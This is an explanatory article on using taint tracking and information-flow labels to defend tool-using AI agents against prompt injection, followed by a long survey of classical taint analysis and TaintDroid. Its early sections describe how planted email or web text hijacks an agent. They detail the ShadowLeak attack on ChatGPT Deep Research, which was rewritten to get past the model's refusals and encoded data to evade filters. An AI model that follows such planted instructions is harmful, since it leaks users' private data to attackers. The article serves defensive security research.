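# Taint tracking for AI agents: following untrusted text into tool calls

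## Tool-using AI agents, prompt injection and the idea of tracking untrusted data

Taint tracking is a computer security method for following data through a program. Software attaches a label, or taint, to data from an untrusted or sensitive source, carries the label along as the program copies and transforms the data, and checks for it before any operation that could do harm. Engineers developed the method for ordinary programs and used it on Android phones and in web applications. More recently, researchers have tried to apply it to AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop and can act through other software, such as by sending email or running commands. They want to defend against prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent carries them out.

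### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, a developer gives it descriptions of tools, which are software functions such as `read_emails` or `send_message`, and the parameters each one takes. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the model's ordinary answers from its tool calls, which are requests to run a named function with particular arguments. Both are sequences of tokens, the fragments of words that models process, and the surrounding software can tell them apart only by the structure of the output. That software is ordinary code that runs the function and can also decline to, so a developer can add a security check there, before the model's request has any effect on the world.

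Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the three latest emails and send the summary to the user's manager. A simple agent would work through the request as follows.

1. The software sends the model a system message, in which the developer has set out general instructions, together with the user's message and the tool descriptions.
2. The model requests `read_emails(number=3)`.
3. The software runs the function and adds the result, the text of three emails, to the record of the conversation.
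4. The software sends the whole record to the model again. The model writes a summary and requests `send_message(recipient, body)`, with the manager's address as the first argument and the summary as the second.
5. The software sends the message, adds a confirmation to the record and queries the model once more. The model returns a closing reply to the user, and the loop ends.

A model's context is all the text it receives at a given step. According to *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025), the context accumulates the system message, the user's request, and every earlier tool call and result. The planner is the part of the agent that decides what to do next. In the simplest design, the planner passes the full context to the model at each step and carries out whatever call the model returns.

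### Prompt injection

Suppose one of the three emails comes from an outsider and contains an instruction to send mail to an address outside the company. From step 3 onwards, that instruction is in the context along with everything else. If the model follows it, the next tool call may name the outsider's address as the recipient and put the user's correspondence in the body. The software receives a well-formed request for a tool the agent has permission to use.

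OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines the attack as one in which a third party, neither the user nor the AI, misleads the model by putting malicious instructions into the conversation. The attacker doesn't need access to the user's account or to the model. They can send the instructions to an email address that accepts mail from strangers, or put them on a web page that the agent might visit.

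The attack works because trusted instructions and untrusted data reach the model as one sequence of text. Agent software records whether each message came from the system, the user, the model or a tool. But before each query it turns the whole conversation into a single string, as Costa and colleagues explain. UT Austin lecture slides on agent security describe the user's request and the attacker's text as the same kind of tokens. The model then generates a likely continuation of the string, and any part of the string can affect the output. Developers can train a model to give priority to the user, which makes attacks less likely to succeed but, as Kim and colleagues note, does not rule them out. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between instructions and data.

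Confusion between data and commands is much older than language models. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recalls that telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as the voice, so a caller could operate the switch by whistling. The fix, which became standard in the 1980s, was to move the signals to a separate channel. Schneier finds the same mixture behind buffer overflows, in which overlong input ends up running as program code, and SQL injection, in which an attacker's text becomes part of a database command. Engineers have addressed such flaws by separating data from commands again. Processors, for example, can mark a region of memory as data that must never run as code. Nobody has an equivalent for a language model's context, since the model's usefulness depends on reading a request and a pile of documents together and working out what the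 request requires of them.

An attacker may not need to write an instruction. Kim and colleagues distinguish prompt injection from what they call data injection, in which the planted text only supplies information and the agent does the damage while trying to help. In their example, a user asks an agent to find a program's installation guide and follow it. The agent retrieves a guide from a fake repository and runs its commands, one of which downloads the attacker's script. The guide contains no attempt to override the user's request, which was to follow the guide. A defence that looks for suspicious instructions could easily miss this attack, because installation guides consist of instructions.

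### A planted email in ChatGPT's Deep Research

In 2025 researchers at the security company Radware made a commercial agent leak private data by this route. The agent was Deep Research, a mode of ChatGPT that spends up to half an hour gathering material and then writes a report. Users can connect it to a Gmail account as well as to the web. In the attack described in Radware's *ShadowLeak*, the target mailbox held a genuine message with an employee's name and address, and the attacker sent it another email containing instructions that could be invisible to a human reader. When the mailbox's owner asked for research on the day's emails about a new employee, the agent read both messages, put the name and address into a URL on a server that the attacker controlled, and opened that URL with its browsing tool. The request itself sent the data to the attacker, even though opening a page looks harmless.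 The user did not approve this step or see any sign of it.

The blunt early versions failed because the model recognised them as malicious and refused. After several rewrites, the researchers had a version that they say succeeded every time in repeated tests. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* confirms the attack but gives a success rate of 50% in testing. Radware tried many variants of the email, which may explain the difference. The researchers, who had demonstrated the attack against a live product, reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August, then acknowledged it and marked it as resolved on 3 September.

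The request left from OpenAI's servers, so security software on the user's computer or the employer's network could not inspect it. A check would have had to run inside the agent, at the tool call. In the version that worked, the agent re-encoded the personal details first, so the layer of software that executed the request received only a meaningless string. A filter that compared outgoing text with the contents of the mailbox would have found no match.

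Blocking one such email does not prevent other attacks of this kind. In July 2026, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days. OpenAI considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). It also doubts that a classifier placed between the agent and the outside world can reliably separate malicious text from ordinary text. It writes that fully developed attacks usually get past such filters because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. If users must approve every step, they stop reading the requests when there are many of them, a problem Costa and colleagues call confirmation fatigue. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, a technical director at the NCSC concluded that defenders should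 concentrate on limiting what a successful injection can do.

### Labels, sources and sinks

Taint tracking suits that aim because it depends on where text came from, and doesn't require judging what the text means or whether its author was hostile. The software labels untrusted or sensitive data at a source, the point where the data enters the system. It then follows fixed propagation rules to pass the label on to whatever it computes from that data. Before carrying out an operation where the data could do harm, called a sink, the software checks the labels and decides whether to proceed.

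In the email example, the source is the result of `read_emails`, or more narrowly the part of it that the outsider wrote. The sink is `send_message`, which takes a recipient and a body. The recipient should come from the user's request, which named the manager. The body has to depend on the outsider's email even when the agent behaves correctly, because the user asked for a summary of all three emails. A rule that banned untrusted influence from the whole call would therefore forbid the task. Costa and colleagues suggest a finer rule for such a tool, under which untrusted data may influence the text of the message but not the decision to call the tool or the choice of recipient. This rule lets the summary go to the manager, provided the labels are accurate, and blocks a call to the outside address because that address came from the outsider's email.

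The check did not establish that the email was an attack. An honest supplier's email would receive the same label, so if the user asked the agent to write to an address the supplier had given, the same rule would block a legitimate message. The rule also allows untrusted text in the body, so the outsider could still slip a false claim or a link to a fraudulent site into the summary. Kim and colleagues illustrate this danger with an agent that mails out news from the web. Because the body is labelled, the software can warn the manager about where the words came from.

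### Protecting secrets and protecting decisions

A confidentiality label records who may learn the data, and it protects secrets. An integrity label records whether untrusted parties could have influenced the data, and it protects decisions. The two properties vary independently. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a search of a company database returns confidential, trusted text, while a search of the public web returns public, untrusted text. Similarly, the outsider's email has low integrity whether or not it contains anything private, and the colleagues' emails beside it may be reliable but still unsuitable to share with outsiders.

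Either kind of check could stop the mail to the outside address. An integrity check would block it because an outsider had influenced the choice of recipient, and a confidentiality check would block it because the recipient had no right to read the colleagues' emails. Other failures would trigger only one of the checks. Kim and colleagues describe a web page with a hidden instruction to delete the user's files. An agent that obeyed it would reveal no secret, so confidentiality labels would not help. A model can also misread a request and send a private summary to the wrong person with no attacker involved, and integrity labels would not catch that mistake. Costa and colleagues point out that confidentiality checks limit the damage from an injection, even though they cannot prevent it. The attacker may still influence where the agent sends material, but only among people who were already allowed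 to read it.

The two older traditions of taint tracking started from privacy and integrity respectively. Trackers on Android phones protected privacy. An app with permission to read private data might send it to a stranger over the network, so the tracker labelled that data and monitored the points where it could leave the phone. Costa and colleagues cite TaintDroid, the best-known system of this type, as an example of tracking that prevents data from leaking out. Defences against injection in web applications protected integrity. The dangerous data was whatever a visitor typed into a form, the sink was a database command or a page shown to other visitors, and the harm came when the system executed the visitor's text as an instruction. An agent with access to a mailbox needs both kinds of protection, because private messages and strangers' messages share one context and the same tool can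 send either out.

In both traditions, a program's code lay between the source and the sink. Code specifies which values each operation reads and writes, so a tracker can follow a label from one to the next. In an agent, a language model lies on that path, and any part of its input may have influenced any part of its output. Even when the model requests a message to the right manager, it has generated the address token by token from a context that included the outsider's email. Can a label that the software attached to that email be carried through the model to the recipient and the body of `send_message`, and still be accurate for each of them?

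## Labels and propagation rules in ordinary programs

A tracker for ordinary software can run alongside the program and update the labels one instruction at a time. Security researchers call this dynamic taint analysis, as opposed to static analysis, which examines the code without running it. Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley (2010) wrote the method out as exact rules in *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis*, partly because researchers who used it kept rediscovering the same limitations.

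### Values with a taint bit

The rules apply to a small programming language with little more than assignments, arithmetic, memory access and jumps to other parts of the program, but it can express programs written in Java or machine code. Every value becomes a pair ⟨v, t⟩, where v is the ordinary value and t is its taint, either T (tainted) or F (untainted). The tracker stores a taint for each variable and memory cell, initially F. A taint policy specifies how new taint enters, how it propagates and what the tracker checks.

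Schwartz and colleagues mainly discuss a policy against attacks that hijack a program's flow of control. In a typical attack, input overwrites a return address, which records where the program should continue when the current function ends. The program then continues at an address of the attacker's choosing. The policy has these rules:

| Operation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Reading input | The value is T. |
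| Using a constant | The value is F. |
| Assignment, `x := e` | x takes the taint of e. |
| Operation on two values with taints t₁ and t₂ | The result has taint t₁ ∨ t₂, so it is T if either operand is T. |
| Loading from memory | The result takes the taint of the cell's content, whatever the taint of its address. |
| Jumping to an address | The jump goes ahead only if the address is F. |

A three-line program shows the rules at work:

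```
1  x := 2 * get_input()
2  y := 5 + x
3  goto y
```

Suppose the input is 20. On line 1, the tracker labels the input as T (tainted) and the constant 2 as F (untainted). Since T ∨ F = T, x becomes ⟨40, T⟩. On line 2, the program adds the untainted constant 5 to x, so y becomes ⟨45, T⟩. Line 3 jumps to address 45, but the address is tainted, so the tracker halts the program.

Any input other than 45 would also have produced the same labels and halted the program, even if the resulting address had been harmless. The policy assumes that legitimate programs never take the address of a jump from input.

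For the same reason, a label survives operations that make data unrecognisable. If an ordinary program had re-encoded the data in the Deep Research attack by computing new characters from the old ones, each step would have passed the label on.

The check can still come too late. When an attacker's input overwrites a return address, the address becomes tainted immediately, but the policy raises an error only when the function returns and the program tries to jump to that address. By then, the function may have changed files or sent data over the network, and halting the program does not undo those actions.

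### From one bit to a lattice

A one-bit label cannot distinguish a stranger's email from a web page, or a medical record from a bank statement. A tracker can store the name of the source instead, but it then needs a more general version of the rule t₁ ∨ t₂ to label a value computed from two inputs with different labels.

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, worked out what that rule has to be. The model has a finite set of security classes, which serve as labels, and a relation between them: A → B means that information in class A may flow into class B. A value computed from one input in class A and another in class B belongs to the join of the two classes, A ⊕ B. The join must satisfy two conditions:

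1. A → A ⊕ B and B → A ⊕ B.
2. If A → C and B → C, then A ⊕ B → C.

The first condition makes the join strict enough. Without it, the rules might allow `c := a + b` while forbidding `c := a`, and a program could still copy a into c by setting b to 0 before the addition. The second condition keeps the join from being stricter than necessary. If a and b may each flow into class C, a program can copy them there separately and multiply the copies, so there is no point in forbidding it from storing `a * b` there directly. Together, the conditions make A ⊕ B the least upper bound of A and B, the lowest class into which both may flow. Classes ordered in this way form a lattice.

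The taint bit is the simplest useful lattice. It has two classes, with F → T, and its join is "or". Military classifications form a longer chain, from unclassified to top secret, and the join of two levels is the higher one. But classes need not form a chain. Denning considers a system that holds medical, financial and criminal records and labels each value with the set of categories it draws on. Medical data may not flow into a file meant for financial data, or the reverse. The join of {medical} and {financial} is {medical, financial}, and a value with that label may enter only a file cleared for both categories.

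### Permitted readers and possible writers

For email, lists of people make more natural labels than categories. A confidentiality label can list everyone who may read the data. A value computed from two inputs may reveal something about both, so only people on both lists may read it. The join of two labels is therefore the intersection of their lists. *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (Myers and Liskov, 1997) gives the example of two inputs with reader sets {r1, r2} and {r2, r3}, whose combination only r2 may read.

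An integrity label can list everyone who may have influenced the data. When a program combines two values, the join of their labels is the union of the two lists, because anyone who influenced either value may have influenced the result. *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model* (Myers and Liskov, 2000) describes confidentiality and integrity labels as duals. A tracker can always remove a reader or add a possible writer without creating a new danger, because either change only restricts what a program may do with the data.

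Suppose an ordinary script pastes together two of the emails from the earlier example, one from a colleague and one from the outsider. The labels might combine as follows:

| Data | Who may read it | Who may have influenced it |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague's email | user, manager, colleague | colleague |
| Outsider's email | user, manager, outsider | outsider |
| Combined text | user, manager | colleague, outsider |

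The script could send the combined text to the manager but not to the outsider, and a rule that accepted only text from inside the company would reject that text.

When a program combines data from several sources, the intersection of their permitted readers can be empty. In an example from Myers and Liskov, Bob prepares a tax return with a program that also uses its supplier's private database. Only Bob may read his tax data and only the supplier may read the database, so nobody may read what the program computes from both. To deliver the finished form to Bob, the program uses the supplier's authority to remove the supplier's restriction, which is called declassification. It has no authority to remove Bob's restriction, so it cannot send his data to anyone else. The model must therefore record who imposed each restriction as well as who may read the data.

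Myers and Liskov add that code can damage integrity without any bad input. A function meant to add two numbers might compute something else, so they give the function its own integrity label and join it with the labels of the arguments.

Instead of following individual values inside a program, a system can label the running program as a whole. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), the source of what became known as the Biba model, uses integrity levels for both programs and data. Under its low-water-mark rule, a program that reads a file drops to the file's level if that is lower than its own:

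new level of program = min(level of program, level of file)

From then on, the program may modify only files at or below its new level. This rule can be applied without knowing what the program does with the data. But a program that reads one unreliable file can lose the ability to write to files it needs, and must restart to regain it. MITRE also describes a strict version, which forbids a program to read anything below its own level. The program then keeps its level but can read much less. A third version records the lowest level of information that could have reached each file, but blocks nothing.

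### When the attacker chooses from a table

A tracker can make two kinds of error, for which Schwartz and colleagues have precise terms. Overtainting means labelling a value as tainted although it does not derive from a source. Undertainting means failing to label a value that does. In a tracker that looks for attacks, overtainting leads to false alarms and undertainting to missed attacks. The three-line program above caused neither, but a small change makes the right label much less obvious:

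```
1  x := get_input()
2  y := load(z + x)
3  goto y
```

Here the program uses the input x to select an entry from a table that begins at address z, loads that entry into y, and jumps to the address in y. The attacker did not write the entry, so its content is untainted. The policy ignores the taint of the address used for a load, so y is untainted too and the jump goes ahead. The tracker has undertainted y, because the attacker's input determined where the program jumps. Nothing limits x to the length of the table, so a suitable input can make the program load any cell in memory and jump to the address stored there.

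The obvious fix is to taint the result of a load if either the address or the content is tainted. TaintCheck, a tracker for compiled programs, offers this as an option. The stricter rule stops the attack, but it also raises an alarm on every non-trivial run of tcpdump, a program for inspecting network traffic. To print a packet, tcpdump reads the packet's first byte and uses it as an index into a table of printing functions. If the byte is 4, for example, it calls the function for IPv4 packets. Since the byte came from the network, the stricter rule taints the address of the printing function, which triggers the alarm. Switch statements, which select one of several cases, can cause the same problem.

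Schwartz and colleagues attribute the tcpdump alarm to overtainting. The label is arguably correct, since the packet did determine which function ran. The alarm is false because the programmer meant the packet to have that much influence and had supplied a table of suitable functions. A taint bit records that data had an influence, but not how much choice this gave the attacker. The same difficulty would arise if an outsider's email determined which of the user's contacts received a message. The address would be copied from the user's own address book, so it would get a trusted label.

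Researchers have disagreed about how serious such errors are. *Tainting is not pointless* (2010) replies to critics who argued that the stricter rule, which they call pointer tainting, inherently produces false alarms and misses attacks. It argues that many of their objections apply to using the rule to study malware, but not to using it to protect programs from memory corruption. The tcpdump alarm occurs in a protective use, so that distinction alone does not resolve it. A tracker would also need a way to recognise a harmless lookup.

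### Influence through branches

In the table lookup, the program at least uses the tainted value to compute an address. In the next program from Schwartz and colleagues, it only tests the value:

```
1  x := get_input()
2  if x = 1 then goto 3 else goto 4
3  y := 1
4  z := 42
```

Suppose y starts at 0. It ends at 1 if the input was 1 and at 0 otherwise, so anyone who sees y learns whether the input was 1. The tracker still leaves y untainted because line 3 assigns it a constant. It also raises no error at the branch, because the policy checks a conditional jump's target address but ignores the taint of the condition.

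Denning distinguishes explicit flows from implicit flows. In an explicit flow, a program copies data or computes a result from it, while in an implicit flow, the data affects whether the program carries out some other operation. The statement `if a = 0 then b := c` can cause both. If a is 0, there is an explicit flow from c to b. Whatever the value of a, there is an implicit flow from a to b, because an unchanged b can also reveal that a is not 0.

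A single branch on a tainted value transmits very little of it. But a program can test each binary digit of a tainted number in turn and set a new variable to 0 or 1 to match, which reproduces the whole number in variables that the tracker treats as clean. Such implicit flows also occur in ordinary code. For example, a program may look up a name in a list by comparing it with each stored name and returning the matching entry. The name determines the result, although the program copies none of it into the result.

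A tracker that only watches for branches on tainted values cannot tell which later assignments depend on those branches. With an input of 1, the program above executes lines 1, 2, 3 and 4 in order. The assignments on lines 3 and 4 both follow the branch, but only the one on line 3 depends on it, because the program reaches line 4 whichever way the branch goes. To see the difference, the tracker would have to examine the path the program did not take, which is not part of the execution. Schwartz and colleagues therefore conclude that purely dynamic analysis cannot compute control dependence, the relation between a branch and the statements whose execution it controls. The tracker could taint everything the program writes after a tainted branch, including z and all later results, but Myers and Liskov consider this too restrictive to be practical.

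A tracker with some information about the program's structure can do better. In the 1970s Fenton designed an abstract computer, the Data Mark Machine, that keeps a label for the program's current position. When the program enters a conditional block, the machine joins the condition's label to the position's label. Every assignment inside the block also receives this joined label, and the machine restores the position's old label when the program leaves the block. In the program above, it would taint y after an input of 1 and leave z untainted.

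Fenton proved that this is sufficient if each variable has a fixed label and the machine refuses forbidden assignments. It fails if the labels change with the contents of the variables, as they do in dynamic taint analysis. Denning demonstrates the failure with a program of Fenton's, in which a is a secret that is either true or false:

```
1  b := false; c := false
2  if not a then c := true
3  if not c then b := true
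```

| | If a is true | If a is false |
|---|---|---|
| Line 2 | The program skips the assignment. c stays false, with no label. | c becomes true and takes the label of a. |
| Line 3 | b becomes true. The condition c has no label, so b gets none. | The program skips the assignment. b stays false, with no label. |
| Result | b is true, the same as a. | b is false, the same as a. |

In both cases the program ends with an unlabelled copy of the secret. The machine changes a label only when an assignment runs, but the copy reveals the secret because an assignment did not run.

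Denning's solution analyses the program before it runs. The compiler finds every variable that a conditional block could change and adds an instruction at the end of the block to update that variable's label, whether or not the assignment took place. In Fenton's program, c would carry the label of a after line 2 in both cases, and b would receive it after line 3.

Checking a program before it runs also prevents a less obvious leak. If a tracker halts a running program to stop a forbidden assignment, the halt can reveal which way a branch that depends on a secret went, whereas a compiler's rejection reveals information only about the code. For this reason, Myers and Liskov built most of their checks into the compiler for Jif, a version of Java with labels.

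### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) states what a perfect defence would achieve, without mentioning labels or instructions. It compares what a system does with what it would have done if some of its users had been inactive.

Let w be a sequence of commands given by various users, and let out(w, u) be what user u sees after the system has carried them out. For a group of users G, let p(w) be the same sequence with all of G's commands deleted. G does not interfere with a second group G′ if

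out(w, u) = out(p(w), u)

for every sequence w and every user u in G′. Goguen and Meseguer also define a version for a particular set of commands. For example, suppose that the commands for creating, changing and deleting a file must not interfere with user u. If the file did not exist at the start, the system must always tell u that it does not exist, whatever anyone has done with those commands since.

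The corresponding requirement for a program with taint labels is that changing only the tainted inputs must never change an untainted output. This covers implicit flows automatically. In the branch example, inputs of 1 and 2 give different values of y, so a tracker that labels y untainted violates the requirement. In the email example, the recipient can count as untainted only if it would be the same whatever the outsider wrote.

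Noninterference is a claim about all possible inputs, and testing it on even one case requires two executions, but a dynamic tracker observes only one. The tracker could try to compensate by treating every possible dependence as real, but *Implicit Flows* suggests that this would produce many false alarms. The study ran JLift, a static checker, on programs in which passwords, cryptographic keys and similar data counted as secret. JLift raised 887 alarms, of which 162 identified real leaks. Implicit flows accounted for 145 of the real leaks and all 725 false alarms. A checker that followed only explicit flows would have raised 17 alarms, all correct, and missed nearly nine-tenths of the leaks.

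Many practical trackers are designed to follow only explicit flows, even though this misses leaks through branches. Researchers later named this weaker guarantee explicit secrecy. The omission is much more dangerous for a tracker that monitors an untrusted phone app than for one that protects a company's own website. An attacker who writes the app can deliberately send everything through branches, whereas one who only supplies data to an honest programmer's website is limited to the branches already in its code.

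Intermediate designs pass taint through some branches and not others. *A Practical Approach for Dynamic Taint Tracking with Control-Flow Relationships* (Hough and Bell, 2021) compares its tracker, Conflux, with existing propagation rules on a benchmark of popular programs. Conflux had the highest F1 score, which falls when a tracker applies labels wrongly or misses labels it should have applied, on 43 of 48 tests. A narrower rule can thus considerably reduce the total error on average in non-malicious software, but an attacker who knows the rule can look for the branches it leaves out.

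### Removing taint

Under the rules so far, a variable loses its taint when the program overwrites it with an untainted value, but arithmetic on a tainted value always gives a tainted result. More and more values therefore become tainted as a program runs, often with less and less justification. Schwartz and colleagues call this taint spread. Some early systems that Denning reviews were stricter and kept the old label even after the program replaced the data.

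The clearest case for removing taint is a function that always returns the same result. Programs for x86 processors often set a value to zero by taking its exclusive-or with itself. Exclusive-or gives 0 wherever two bits match, so `a xor a` is always 0, but the ordinary rule for two operands taints the result if `a` is tainted. TaintCheck and another tracker, TEMU, recognise this idiom. Recognising constant functions in general is much harder, because the tracker would have to show that arbitrary code gives the same result for every input.

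A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a number that looks random. The output depends on the input, so the taint is accurate. But finding an input that produces a chosen output is computationally infeasible, and an attacker who cannot choose the output may be unable to do anything useful with it. Schwartz and colleagues say a tracker can treat the result as untainted for some purposes. They also mention work by Newsome and colleagues on measuring how much control an input gives over an output, which would replace a yes-or-no label with an amount.

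Untainting a hash makes sense in a tracker that guards jump addresses but would be a mistake in one that guards private data. If an app sent out the hash of a phone number, the recipient could hash every possible phone number and look for the match. Whether removing a label is safe therefore depends on what the label protects as well as on the function.

If a program checks that an index lies within a table before using it, an attacker can no longer use the index to reach arbitrary memory. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that a tracker could then treat the result of the lookup as untainted. This would remove the false alarm in a program like tcpdump, provided that the program made such a check and the tracker recognised it. It would be safe only if every entry in the table were acceptable, which the programmer has to know because the check shows only that the index is in range. Web applications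 face a similar problem with functions that clean up text from visitors.

Deliberately deciding to trust such data is called endorsement, the integrity counterpart of declassification. Myers and Liskov's model lets someone with the necessary authority endorse data that is more trustworthy than its history of influences suggests. The model controls who may endorse data and whom the endorsement affects, but it does not determine when endorsement is justified, because the labels do not record the reasons for it.

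Without such decisions, labels gradually stop distinguishing between pieces of data. MITRE considered a version of the low-water-mark rule in which both programs and files can lose integrity. A program drops to the level of the lowest-integrity file it has read, any file it then modifies drops to the program's level, and neither rises again. Careless use could leave every program and file at the lowest level any of them had touched. This happens faster when one label covers a large amount of data, because a single tainted item then taints everything stored with it.

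## Where labels are kept: TaintDroid on Android

A separate label for every byte gives the most precise results, but the labels take up memory, and the processor has to update them whenever the data changes. Phones in 2010 had little memory or processing power to spare. At the time, the trackers that could follow data through a whole system ran that system inside an emulator, a program that imitates the hardware, and updated labels with each machine instruction. The tracking made programs 2 to 20 times slower, on top of the slowdown from the emulator itself.

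*TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2010) describes a tracker fast enough to run on a phone in normal use. The tracker is a modified version of Android that labels private data such as locations and phone numbers, follows the labels through apps, and records which app sent the data over the network and where. It reports these transfers but does not block them. The researchers later updated the system and repeated their study in a longer paper, *TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2014).

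Android's permissions controlled whether an app could read the user's location, but did not show where the app sent it. Searching the phone's outgoing traffic for the location would not reliably find it, because a location is a pair of numbers that keeps changing.

### One tag for a variable, an array, a message or a file

Developers wrote Android apps in Java and compiled them into bytecode, a set of instructions for a processor that exists only in software. On the phone, the Dalvik virtual machine executed the bytecode. Each app ran in its own copy of Dalvik. Enck and colleagues put the tracking rules into Dalvik, so they could monitor an app without changing it or having its source code.

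Dalvik also has information that a machine-code tracker lacks, namely where each variable begins and ends and whether it holds a number or a reference to an object. Such a tracker can mistakenly taint the stack pointer, the address through which a program finds its local variables, and the taint then spreads uncontrollably. TaintDroid avoids this error because it labels variables instead of raw memory.

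Each label is a 32-bit tag in which each bit stands for one kind of private data, such as location, phone number or microphone input. If an app combines a location with a phone number, the result has both bits set. The tags represent Denning's lattice of categories, and a processor can compute the join of two tags quickly, with a single "or" operation.

TaintDroid stores these tags at several levels of detail:

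| Data | Where the tag is | What the tag covers |
|---|---|---|
| Variable | Next to the variable in memory | That variable |
| Array, including the characters of a text string | Next to the array | Every element |
| Message between apps | Inside the message | Every value in the message |
| File | In the file system's record of the file's attributes | The whole file |

A shared tag for an array saves memory, especially for text, because all the characters in a string usually have the same origin. But it can cause overtainting. Suppose an app stores a public number in the first position of an array and a coordinate of the user's location in the second. The whole array now has the location tag, so the app gets a tainted value when it reads the public number back.

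For table lookups, TaintDroid uses the stricter rule, under which the result takes the tags of both the table and the index. Programs often convert text by looking up each character in a table. To capitalise an "a", a program can use it as an index and retrieve an "A". If the result took only the table's tag, capitalising a private message this way would remove the message's tag.

TaintDroid also has a rule for small numbers. When a program converts a number between −128 and 127 into an object, Java returns a reference to an existing, untagged object that other parts of the app may also be using. Tagging that object would taint the same number everywhere else in the app, so TaintDroid attaches the number's tag to the reference and adds it to whatever the program later reads through that reference.

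Apps exchange data through Binder, Android's messaging system. TaintDroid gives each message the union of the tags of everything in it, and every value the receiving app reads from the message gets that combined tag. According to the 2010 paper, this is faster and more secure than tagging each value separately. With separate tags, a dishonest app could unpack a series of numbers as text and lose some of the tags.

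The researchers later built a more precise version that records which bytes of a message are tainted. They compared the two versions in a test that only exchanged messages. A single tag per message made the exchange 35% to 230% slower than on ordinary Android, depending on message size, while byte-level tags made it 50% to 475% slower.

A file's tag preserves the label after the app that wrote the file has closed. The original TaintDroid also used file tags as sources. It tagged the address book file, so everything an app read from that file was tainted. The 2014 version instead tags the results that apps receive when they query the address book.

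### From the GPS service to the network

On Android, an app does not read the GPS hardware directly. It asks a location service, which is a trusted part of the system, and receives the reading in a message. Enck and colleagues trace a reading through both programs in nine steps:

1. The location service obtains the reading, and code that the researchers added there marks it as location data.
2. That code calls a function inside Dalvik, which sets the location bit in the reading's tag.
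3. Dalvik carries the tag along as the location service works with the reading.
4. The location service puts the reading into a message for the app. The modified Binder library gives the message a tag that combines the tags of its contents.
5. The kernel, the core of the operating system, delivers the message without needing to know about the tag.
6. On the app's side, the Binder library takes the tag from the message and assigns it to every value the app reads from it.
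7. The app's own copy of Dalvik follows the tag through the app's code by the same rules.
8. The app calls a library function that sends data over the network. This is the sink.
9. The library looks up the tag of the outgoing data, finds the location bit and reports the transfer.

The app takes no part in the tracking. It can add or read tags through TaintDroid's library, but the library has no function for removing them, because a dishonest app could use such a function to hide that data is private.

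### Native methods

Some of Android's functions are native methods, written in C or C++ and compiled for the phone's processor. Dalvik can call them but does not execute their instructions, so TaintDroid cannot follow labels through them. After a native method finishes, TaintDroid has to assign the right tags to the value the method returned and to any other variables it changed.

The researchers checked all 186 of Dalvik's internal methods in Android 2.3.4 by hand and found that only five needed extra code to pass on tags. One of these copies the contents of one array into another, and several others let a program examine and call its own code while running.

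A much larger group of native methods, 2,844 by the researchers' count in Android 2.1, connects Java code to system libraries. The researchers can write a profile for each method that lists where information flows, for example from the second argument to the return value. They wrote profiles only as needed, and left the full set to a future tool that would analyse the source code automatically. A person or a tool can write a profile because the source code shows what the method does, but a language model has no such code.

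Methods without a profile get a fallback rule:

tag of return value = union of the tags of all arguments

The rule is correct for a function such as cosine, which computes one number from another. It overtaints when the result does not depend on every argument. If a method receives a location and a file name but computes its result from the file name alone, the result still gets the location tag.

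The rule can also miss a flow when a method handles objects, because information can then leave the method by a route other than the return value. For example, a method might copy private data into an object that the app passed to it and return only a success code. The rule would taint the success code but leave the copy untagged. Enck and colleagues extended the rule to arrays and text strings, but not to objects in general. Of the 2,844 methods, 913 used no objects, so the rule could not miss a flow in them. The other 1,931 may contain flows that it misses.

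These measures cover only the native code that comes with the phone. Apps can also include their own native code, which TaintDroid blocks from loading. In mid-2010 this affected about 5% of the popular free apps. When the researchers repeated their study in 2012, two of the 20 apps they could still obtain would not run for this reason.

### What thirty apps sent

For the 2010 study, the researchers began with 1,100 popular free apps. They kept the 358 that could use the internet as well as the phone's location, camera or microphone, and picked 30 of those at random. They then used all 30 by hand for a little over 100 minutes in total.

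TaintDroid flagged 105 network connections. The researchers judged 37 of them clearly legitimate, mostly because an app was using Google Maps, which needs a location to return the right map. The other 68 came from 20 apps that the researchers classed as using private data suspiciously. Fifteen apps sent the user's location to advertising or analytics servers. Only two of those showed a licence agreement, and neither agreement mentioned the practice. Seven apps sent the phone's unique hardware number to their own servers without telling the user. One app transmitted the phone number and SIM card details every time the phone started.

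Four of the 15 apps sent the location in a binary format, which a search for readable coordinates would have missed. TaintDroid logged a component called FlurryAgent receiving a tainted message from the location service shortly before FlurryAgent sent a report to its own server.

The tags did not identify which transfers were suspicious, so the researchers judged that from the destination and from whether the user had agreed, for example by choosing "use my location" in a weather app. In 2012 they found a to-do list app sending address-book entries to two outside servers. It did this when the user put a contact's name in a task's title, and it was probably an accident. The tag correctly showed where the name had come from, but could not show whether anyone had meant to collect it.

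In 2012 the researchers could test updated versions of 18 of the original apps, and a similar fraction used private data suspiciously. Eight of the 15 apps that had sent locations to advertisers or analytics firms were still available. The researchers saw three of them still sending locations. The other five may have stopped, or the tests may not have triggered the behaviour.

### False alarms from the subscriber number

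Enck and colleagues report no false positives, apart from one type of data that they had to stop tracking. They checked the flagged messages against a recording of the network traffic, which is good evidence where the private data was readable. For binary messages, they relied on timing and the system's logs. They could not measure how many transfers TaintDroid missed because they did not have the apps' source code.

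The exception was the IMSI, a 15-digit number that identifies a mobile subscriber. Its first digits give the country and network, and the rest identify the person. TaintDroid tagged the whole number as private. But Android often uses the country and network codes as settings and includes them in messages that carry unrelated data. Since each message has only one tag, everything else in those messages became tainted too. The receiving programs passed the taint on in further messages until it had spread through the system.

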